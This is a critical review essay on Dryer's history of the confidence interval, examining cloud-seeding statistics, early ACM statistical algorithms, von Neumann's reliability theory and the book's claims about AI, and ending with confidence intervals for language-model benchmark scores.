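The councilman's joke about receipts fairly described the statistical problem. In *Physical View of Cloud Seeding*, Tribus phrases the problem as "Would it have rained, anyway?" and treats this question as central to the controversy since 1946.

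One way to estimate the effect of cloud seeding is to predict from past records how much rain would have fallen without it. An affiliate of Krick's company seeded parts of Manitoba and Saskatchewan in the summers of 1953 and 1954, and Warren Godson compared the nine seeded months with records going back to 1923. His best estimate was that seeding had reduced rainfall by 14.1%, and he gave odds of 19 to 1 that the true reduction was between 0.2% and 24.6%.

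This is a true confidence interval, because odds of 19 to 1 are 95%, and it is a better example of Dryer's chosen tool than anything in the bombing papers. Godson also misread it in the way Hacking warned about, by attaching the 95% to the particular range. Dryer, however, reports no appreciable difference between seeded and unseeded clouds. Godson's interval just excludes zero, so a test at the 5% level would have found a decrease. The "no significant differences" in the passage she quotes are between areas, months and years.

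His interval allows for chance but not for a change in the weather. If storms took a different track in those two summers, rainfall could have dropped even without the silver iodide. Randomization addresses this by selecting at random which suitable days to seed, so that the seeder cannot pick the promising ones and the unseeded days provide a fair comparison. Commercial operators disliked it because it meant leaving good clouds unseeded. At a conference that Neyman's laboratory held in 1956, guests toasted "to the Cloud Seeder who is not afraid of Randomization!" Three years later, Neyman and Scott withdrew from California's randomized trial in Santa Barbara, writing that it needed a new design.

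### The Arizona experiments

The meteorologists Louis Battan and Richard Kassander ran a randomized cloud-seeding experiment over the Santa Catalinas. Planes released silver iodide in two programmes between 1957 and 1964, which included 212 experimental days. Battan and Kassander contributed a short paper to the volume on weather modification that Le Cam and Neyman (1967) edited for the *Proceedings of the Fifth Berkeley Symposium on Mathematical Statistics and Probability*. Osborn (1972), in *Weather Modification in Arizona, 1971*, calls the experiment's results uncertain but says they implied less rain, both on the mountains and downwind of them. Further seeding in 1971 made no significant difference.

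In 1971 Neyman and Herbert Osborn, who worked at the Department of Agriculture's watershed research centre in Tucson, published what they called evidence of a "widespread effect" of the Arizona seeding, reaching well beyond the target. Neyman's group re-evaluated the experiment in 1972, adding Battan's radar data and cloud photographs to hourly rain gauge readings. Dryer reports the result as an apparent 73% loss of rain, but she gives no significance level and does not say which gauges, hours or days the figure covers.

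Those details matter because the analysts used a computer to examine many different groups of gauges. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the analyst chooses one comparison before seeing the data. With twenty independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Neighbouring gauges catch the same storms, so comparisons between them are not independent and the true figure would differ from 64%, but the stated 5% still wouldn't hold. Nor does it hold if an analyst notices a dry patch on the map and then tests it with the same readings.

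Small experiments make this worse. In 1977 Neyman asked what chance a trial of 100 or 200 days would have of detecting a real change of 20%, and said that if the answer was only 10% or 20% the design should change. Suppose the standard deviation of daily rainfall is one and a half times its average, which is plausible where many days are dry. With 100 seeded and 100 unseeded days, the difference between the two averages typically strays from the truth by

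1.5 × √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.21, or 21% of average rainfall.

If the real change were 20%, the trial would then give a statistically significant result only about 16% of the time. The estimate would have to be about 42% or more to be significant, which is at least twice the real change. A very large estimated loss in a trial of this size is therefore a reason for caution, even if it is significant.

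Dryer writes that Neyman considered the Arizona experiments not to be randomized, which contradicts Osborn. She may have been thinking of Whitetop, a trial in Missouri. Neyman had noticed signs of distant effects in a Swiss experiment and turned to Whitetop to see whether they were general. This was the right way to test a pattern found after the fact, but Neyman concluded in *Field Experimentation in Weather Modification* that something must have gone wrong with Whitetop's randomization. *Hypothetical Explanations of the Negative Apparent Effects of Cloud Seeding*, by his group, found that in the set of days with the largest apparent losses, the seeded days were already hotter and less cloudy hours before seeding began, so seeding cannot have caused that difference.

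Braham, the Chicago meteorologist who organized Whitetop, objected in the same exchange to conclusions drawn from its rainfall or radar data alone. He had designed the trial to study cloud physics as well, so that any apparent effect would have a physical explanation. Two other meteorologists, Simpson and Dennis, did offer a mechanism for distant losses, suggesting that the anvil, the spreading top of a large storm cloud, could wipe out smaller clouds. Neyman found this intelligible but thought the real mechanism was more complex. The National Academy of Sciences took the idea of distant effects seriously enough to treat it separately in 1973 (Long 2001).

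Chance can also make an experiment appear to succeed. According to Rangno (2025), large increases in snowfall at Climax, Colorado, came from natural storms that happened to be heavier on the seeded days, and a similar "lucky random draw" made the results at Wolf Creek Pass look better than they were. Those results helped win funding for a larger project before the Climax findings were retracted at a conference in 1979.

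### War and sugar beets

Dryer argues that weather control inherited its methods from aerial war. The two fields did share people and equipment. Langmuir and Schaefer had studied smoke screens for the military, the Phoenix company bought surplus smoke generators and bombers, and Neyman and Scott went from analyzing bomb patterns to analyzing rain gauge data. The armed forces also ran seeding trials. In Project SCUD, which began in 1952, meteorologists at New York University forecast storms off the east coast while naval personnel did the randomizing, seeding and observing, as Wells and Wells describe in *Note on Project SCUD*.

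The statistics used in cloud seeding trials came from farm trials rather than from bombing analysis. A seeding trial compares treated days with untreated ones, much as a farm trial compares fertilized plots with unfertilized ones, and statisticians had learned to randomize in farm trials. The bombing tables started from a known error and gave the chance of a hit. Dryer also ties the first wave of seeding to the Korean War, but that war began in June 1950, after the Phoenix and Navajo contracts. The "retired B-52 bombers" she says the Phoenix company had cannot have been wartime surplus, because the B-52 first flew in 1952.

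Less evidence supports Dryer's suggestion that the sugar beet belt became a target for seeding. Rainmakers did work in Michigan and Colorado, which both grew beets, but farmers short of rain bought seeding whatever they grew. The customers in her chapter on seeding are water suppliers, ranchers, townships and counties, and she does not cite a contract with a beet grower or a sugar company.

### Seeding since then

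In 1977 Neyman concluded that cloud seeding was not a reliably confirmed remedy for drought, although he still believed that it affected rainfall far from the target. Later reviews support his conclusion about drought more than his belief about distant rainfall. In *Critical Assessment of Hygroscopic Seeding of Convective Clouds for Rainfall Enhancement* (2003), Silverman recalls his earlier finding on ice-forming seeding of convective clouds, the kind that bring summer showers. Analysts had found positive effects after the fact, often for reasons outside the original theory, but no later experiment had confirmed them. *Approaches to Observe Anthropogenic Aerosol-Cloud Interactions* (2015) also calls the results of seeding inconclusive despite very large efforts.

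A randomized experiment in northern Israel from 2013 to 2020 estimated that seeding increased rainfall by 1.8%, with a 95% interval from an 11% decrease to a 16% increase. The Israel Water Authority stopped its seeding programme as a result. Researchers in Switzerland now use seeding mainly to study clouds. They release particles from a drone into winter cloud and measure the ice crystals that form downwind. Seeding can clearly change a cloud, but it is much harder to show that it increases precipitation.

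Arizona is still paying for cloud seeding. Pinal County, north of Tucson, spent nearly $220,000 on a programme that it credits with 34,000 acre-feet of rain in 2025, according to InMaricopa's *Pinal County says cloud seeding produced 34,000 acre-feet of rain in 2025*. That is about $6.50 per acre-foot (the volume that covers an acre to a depth of one foot), a low price if the rain would not have fallen without the flights.

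## From statistical tables to computer code and AI

In the 1950s Neyman's group began sending its rainfall figures to an IBM 701, which IBM had called "the defense calculator" during development. Dryer's final chapter follows the confidence interval from there into programming languages. FORTRAN handled numerical calculation, and ALGOL let people write mathematical methods as procedures. Programmers first coded routine tools such as regression, then the standard probability distributions in the 1960s and confidence intervals in the 1960s and 1970s.

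These programs replaced printed tables. To calculate a 95% confidence interval from nine values, someone used to look up the multiplier 2.306. Algorithm 344, published in 1969, calculates the probabilities that another program needs to find this multiplier for any sample size without a table. The tables remained useful for checking the code. In a test that Dryer quotes, a programmer ran Algorithm 322 on a Control Data computer and compared its output with known values at the 0.95 and 0.99 levels.

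The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which Dryer misnames "American Computing Machinery", published the programs in a numbered series. A contributor could submit an algorithm, a certification (a report on testing someone else's algorithm) or a remark. ALGOL contributors had to use eleven standard procedures, such as "inreal" and "outreal", for input and output. Dryer thinks this rule imposed "a language and logic of efficiency" on mathematics. A plainer explanation is that ALGOL 60 did not define input and output, so without agreed names a program from one laboratory would not run at another.

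### Algorithm 516

Dryer reproduces one of these programs, Algorithm 516, as an illustration but does not explain it. J. W. McKean and T. A. Ryan published it in 1977. It estimates how far one population is shifted from another and calculates lower and upper limits for that shift. A later routine from NAG, a British maker of numerical software, offers the same method. The user supplies two samples and a confidence level, and the routine returns the estimate and its limits.

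Suppose five fertilized plots yield 12, 15, 17, 20 and 26 sacks of grain, and five unfertilized plots yield 10, 11, 13, 14 and 18. Subtracting each unfertilized yield from each fertilized one gives 25 differences, which run from −6 to 16. The middle difference, 4 sacks, is the estimate. Dropping the two lowest and the two highest differences gives an interval from −2 to 13.

We find how many differences to drop by counting possible outcomes. If the fertilizer did nothing, all 252 ways of dividing ten ranked plots into two groups of five would be equally likely. An interval that drops two differences at each end misses the true shift in only 8 of them, so its confidence level is really 96.8%. Dropping three at each end would lower it to 94.4%, so no choice gives exactly 95% with samples this small.

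According to NAG's manual, this interval corresponds to the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two samples. Zero lies between −2 and 13, so the test does not rule out that the fertilizer had no effect. Algorithm 516 does calculate a true confidence interval.

Working with 25 differences hardly requires a computer, but two samples of a thousand values each produce a million differences. The iterative method avoids sorting them all. The program shifts one sample by a trial amount, counts how the two samples then rank against each other, and adjusts the shift until the count reaches the required number.

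The method assumes random samples from two populations whose distributions have the same shape, which need not be normal. The program cannot check whether the plots were chosen at random. If a clerk types 260 instead of 26, the estimate is still 4, but the upper limit rises from 13 to 247.

### Labour and doubt

Dryer argues that code hid both the human labour and the philosophical doubts in statistical work. A published algorithm did not show who had collected the data, how they had sorted it or who had punched the cards. In the interwar years, she writes, a person who computed confidence was part statistician, part philosopher and part farmer or industrialist. The algorithms of the 1960s and 1970s were "literally designed to replace" such people.

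Computers hid the human labour behind statistics, as printed tables and charts had already done. Before Neyman's group could re-evaluate the Arizona seeding, somebody had to put hourly rainfall for 212 days onto cards. Shewhart's control chart had similarly hidden the work of making the thousands of observations behind it. Ochigame (2020), in *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness*, adds that until late in the twentieth century people, often women, did most of the calculating for insurers and other users of statistics.

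The claim about doubt is harder to judge. The clover testers in Cracow had asked whether their sample was random, but a user of Algorithm 516 could get an answer without doing so. The ACM did publish doubts about the programs themselves. The index of its algorithms at Netlib, an online library of mathematical software, lists two later remarks on Algorithm 487, a 1974 program for comparing a small sample with a theoretical distribution, including one by the program's author. But remarks like these don't address whether a user's sample is sound, and even a correct program can process a bad one.

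Computers also made some doubts easier to investigate. In a 1977 passage that Dryer quotes, Neyman welcomed them because they made it relatively easy to study statistical tests by Monte Carlo simulation. A statistician can simulate rainfall for thousands of trials, build a 20% effect into each, run the test on all of them and count how often it finds the effect, which would have been too much calculation for the two adding machines in Warsaw.

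The newspaper articles that Dryer collects show a different public worry, as when the *Guardian* in 1967 imagined algorithms "burying desks in decision-making trees" and telling civil servants what to decide. These algorithms sound like printed charts of yes-or-no questions, not computer programs. If so, they support her view that people as well as machines can carry out an algorithm.

### Von Neumann's unreliable parts

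Dryer also finds confidence intervals in the early theory of computing machines. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952) considered how to build a dependable machine from parts that sometimes fail. His lectures on the problem, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, were published in 1956.

His solution was to carry each signal on a bundle of wires instead of a single wire, and to clean up the bundle after each operation. In the simplest version, a component takes three wires at random and passes on whatever the majority carry. Its output is wrong only if at least two of the three are wrong. If a share α of the wires is wrong beforehand, the share afterwards is

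3α² − 2α³

so 10% falls to 2.8%, and a second pass brings it down to 0.2%.

This assumes that the majority components never fail. For a network of another kind of component, von Neumann assumed that each component fails 0.5% of the time. He read a bundle as "yes" if at least 93% of its wires were live and as "no" if at most 7% were. Anything in between fell in a "zone of uncertainty" and counted as a malfunction. About 3% of operations would malfunction with 1,000 wires to a bundle, and fewer than one in a billion with 10,000. A machine with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to average eight hours between errors, which he called impractical with the technology of the day.

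Dryer groups these limits with confidence intervals, but 7% and 93% are thresholds for reading a signal, not estimates of an unknown quantity. The calculation behind them is closer to Shewhart's control chart, which also starts from an assumed failure rate. For example, if 10,000 components each fail 0.5% of the time, about 50 will fail in any operation, give or take 7.

Dryer also quotes von Neumann as saying that nobody had yet proved that such systems control error. In his text, that remark introduces the analysis meant to show that they do, if the bundles are large enough and the parts are good enough. She says this school saw machines as "thinking" entities, but von Neumann supports this less clearly than she suggests. He warned that by "neuron" he meant a component that "might equally well have been called an electrical relay", though he later compared his design with the nervous system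 and found both similarities and deep differences.

Von Neumann better supports Dryer's more general point that uncertainty is at the foundation of computing. He treated error as an essential part of how a machine works, as important to the design as its correct logic. But this uncertainty entered computing through probability theory in general, not through the confidence interval.

### What Dryer says about AI

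Dryer writes that confidence intervals are "built into the material fabric of artificial intelligence", that they are a "tuning apparatus" for assessing other algorithms, and that they became algorithms themselves when programmers wrote and certified code for them. In her introduction, which draws on her 2018 essay, she places them in "the DNA of digital computing". In the chapter on weather, she calls artificial rain "a central experiment in the evolution of artificial intelligence".

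Algorithm 516 is enough to establish the claim about code. The claim about assessing other algorithms holds for Monte Carlo methods, since a simulation is a sample and has sampling error. It is less clear for Dryer's other example, linear programming, which is a kind of planning problem. The simplex algorithm solves such problems exactly for the numbers supplied, so any uncertainty lies in those numbers, such as how much water a crop will need. Dryer cites a 1968 dissertation that used linear programming to study the use of Colorado River water on farms in Yuma County, Arizona, but she does not give an interval from it.

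The claim about a "material fabric" is the most ambitious and the least specific. AI systems do not need to calculate confidence intervals to learn, and Dryer does not say that they do, though a reader might take her that way. In the main stage of its training, a language model receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. If it gives the actual next word a probability of 0.2, its error score is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. The training program then changes the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the score. Raising the probability to 0.25 would reduce the score to 1.39. The program repeats this over a huge amount of text, without setting a confidence level or computing a confidence limit.

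This is a form of maximum likelihood, the method of choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. It is associated with Neyman's rival, Fisher. Amstat News (2023), the American Statistical Association's magazine, includes likelihood and information, from Fisher's 1922 paper, among the concepts central to AI. It also stresses Bayesian methods, and Brower's *Genealogy of Algorithms* gives Bayes and Laplace the central place. Neyman meant his intervals to work without the prior probabilities that Bayesian methods require. If AI has a statistical basis, more of it seems to come from Fisher and Bayes than from the statistics developed in Warsaw.

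Dryer shows that analysts put cloud-seeding data on early computers and that by the 1970s others were using decision trees in weather prediction and farm planning. She does not name any AI method that came out of cloud seeding.

Dryer's later statements on AI concern water more than confidence intervals. In her 2020 talk *AI and its Computing Landscapes*, she connected AI with water policy, weather modification and farm technology, and saw a growing gap between the people with access to the data and those most at risk from climate change. According to the abstract for Caltech's *Humanities Job Talk*, debates about automated decisions have neglected the environment. She also edited *Water Justice and Technology*, by Anson, Ballestero and colleagues, whose subtitle refers to "computational resource control". This argument depends on who owns the measurements and who goes without water, and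 it would hold even if the confidence interval had little to do with AI. The Social Science Research Council lists Dryer in the citation library of its Just Tech programme, which fits her interest in technology and power.

### Error bars on language models

Confidence intervals do have a place in AI once a model is trained and somebody wants to know how good it is. Suppose a model answers 27 of 30 difficult mathematics questions correctly. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of

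0.9 ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 30)

or 79% to 101%, and no model can score 101%. If the model gets all 30 right, the formula gives 100% plus or minus nothing, as if thirty questions had settled the matter.

Wilson's 1927 interval avoids both results. It gives 74% to 97% for the model with 27 correct answers and 89% to 100% for the one with a perfect score. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argued in 2025 that the usual formula is fine for benchmarks with thousands of questions but generally makes error bars too narrow on small, specialized ones. They recommend Bayesian and non-Bayesian alternatives.

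Many published scores have no interval, and readers can misinterpret the ones that do. Suppose two models take the same 200-question test and score 78% and 83%. The evidence can favour the better model even though their separate intervals, about 72% to 84% and 78% to 88%, overlap. Both models answered the same questions, so the useful information is in the questions where their results differ. If only the better model was right on 14 questions and only the weaker one was right on 4, the interval for the difference is about 1 to 9 percentage points in favour of the better model.

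The interval also assumes that the questions are a random sample from some larger set that the tester cares about. Developers often choose questions because they are hard or because they are easy to mark, and some of the answers may be in the model's training data. Neither problem affects the width of the interval. Dryer's point about hidden doubts applies better here than to training, because evaluation software will print a margin of error whether or not anyone has asked what the questions represent.

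### How much the history explains

Dryer defines algorithmic computing so broadly that it is hard to say what falls outside it. Ochigame begins a comparable history in the 1620s, when English mathematicians drew up tables for setting fair terms on farm leases, especially on church land. At 10% interest, £100 due in seven years is worth £51 today, and a landlord with a table could find that figure without knowing how to calculate it. This too reorders information by mathematical rules. Dryer could reasonably reply that she is using the term for a particular movement, multinational and based on axioms, that ran from the 1920s to the 1970s. But if the dates are part of the definition, she cannot also claim to have discovered that algorithmic computing began after the First World War.

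She could narrow the subject to procedures whose error rate is stated in advance. This would include Pytkowski's limits and Algorithm 516 but exclude the lease tables, the simplex algorithm and the training of neural networks. The last two would be large omissions from a history of algorithmic decision-making.

A tool's use in many places does not show that it caused what happened there. Dryer partly accepts this. She rejects technological and mathematical determinism, and says these designs came to power through "much larger human forces". On that view, the confidence interval may only mark where people and money were going anyway. To show that it did more, she would need to identify decisions that would have gone differently without it.

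Ochigame's history of insurance comes closer to this. In 1881 American life insurers began charging different rates by race, and they defended the practice with average death rates. In 1884 Julius Chappelle, a Black legislator in Massachusetts, proposed a ban. He and his allies argued from the future prospects of African Americans instead of past deaths, and the bill passed. Overcoming the insurers' statistical argument changed the law, but the statistic was an average rather than an interval. Israel's recent decision to stop seeding clouds did depend on an interval, and there the statistics helped to end a programme. This runs against Dryer's account of the 1950s, in which inconclusive results became a reason for more experiments.

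Dryer's claim about harm raises a similar difficulty. She writes of the "often-devastating impact" of the systems she studies, but a bombing campaign can be devastating even if its probability tables make it no worse. The best reply is that calculations can do harm when people use them to decide which objections count. Ochigame describes how American insurers in the 1970s answered civil rights and feminist critics with "actuarial fairness", the idea that each person should pay for her own risk. The insurers presented fairness as a technical matter that activists could not judge, and this argument helped the industry defeat the activists' campaign for federal unisex insurance laws by the early 1980s. An employer can now use an accuracy score in the same way. Reporting that a hiring model is 90% accurate, give or take a point, does not address whether a model should screen applicants at all.
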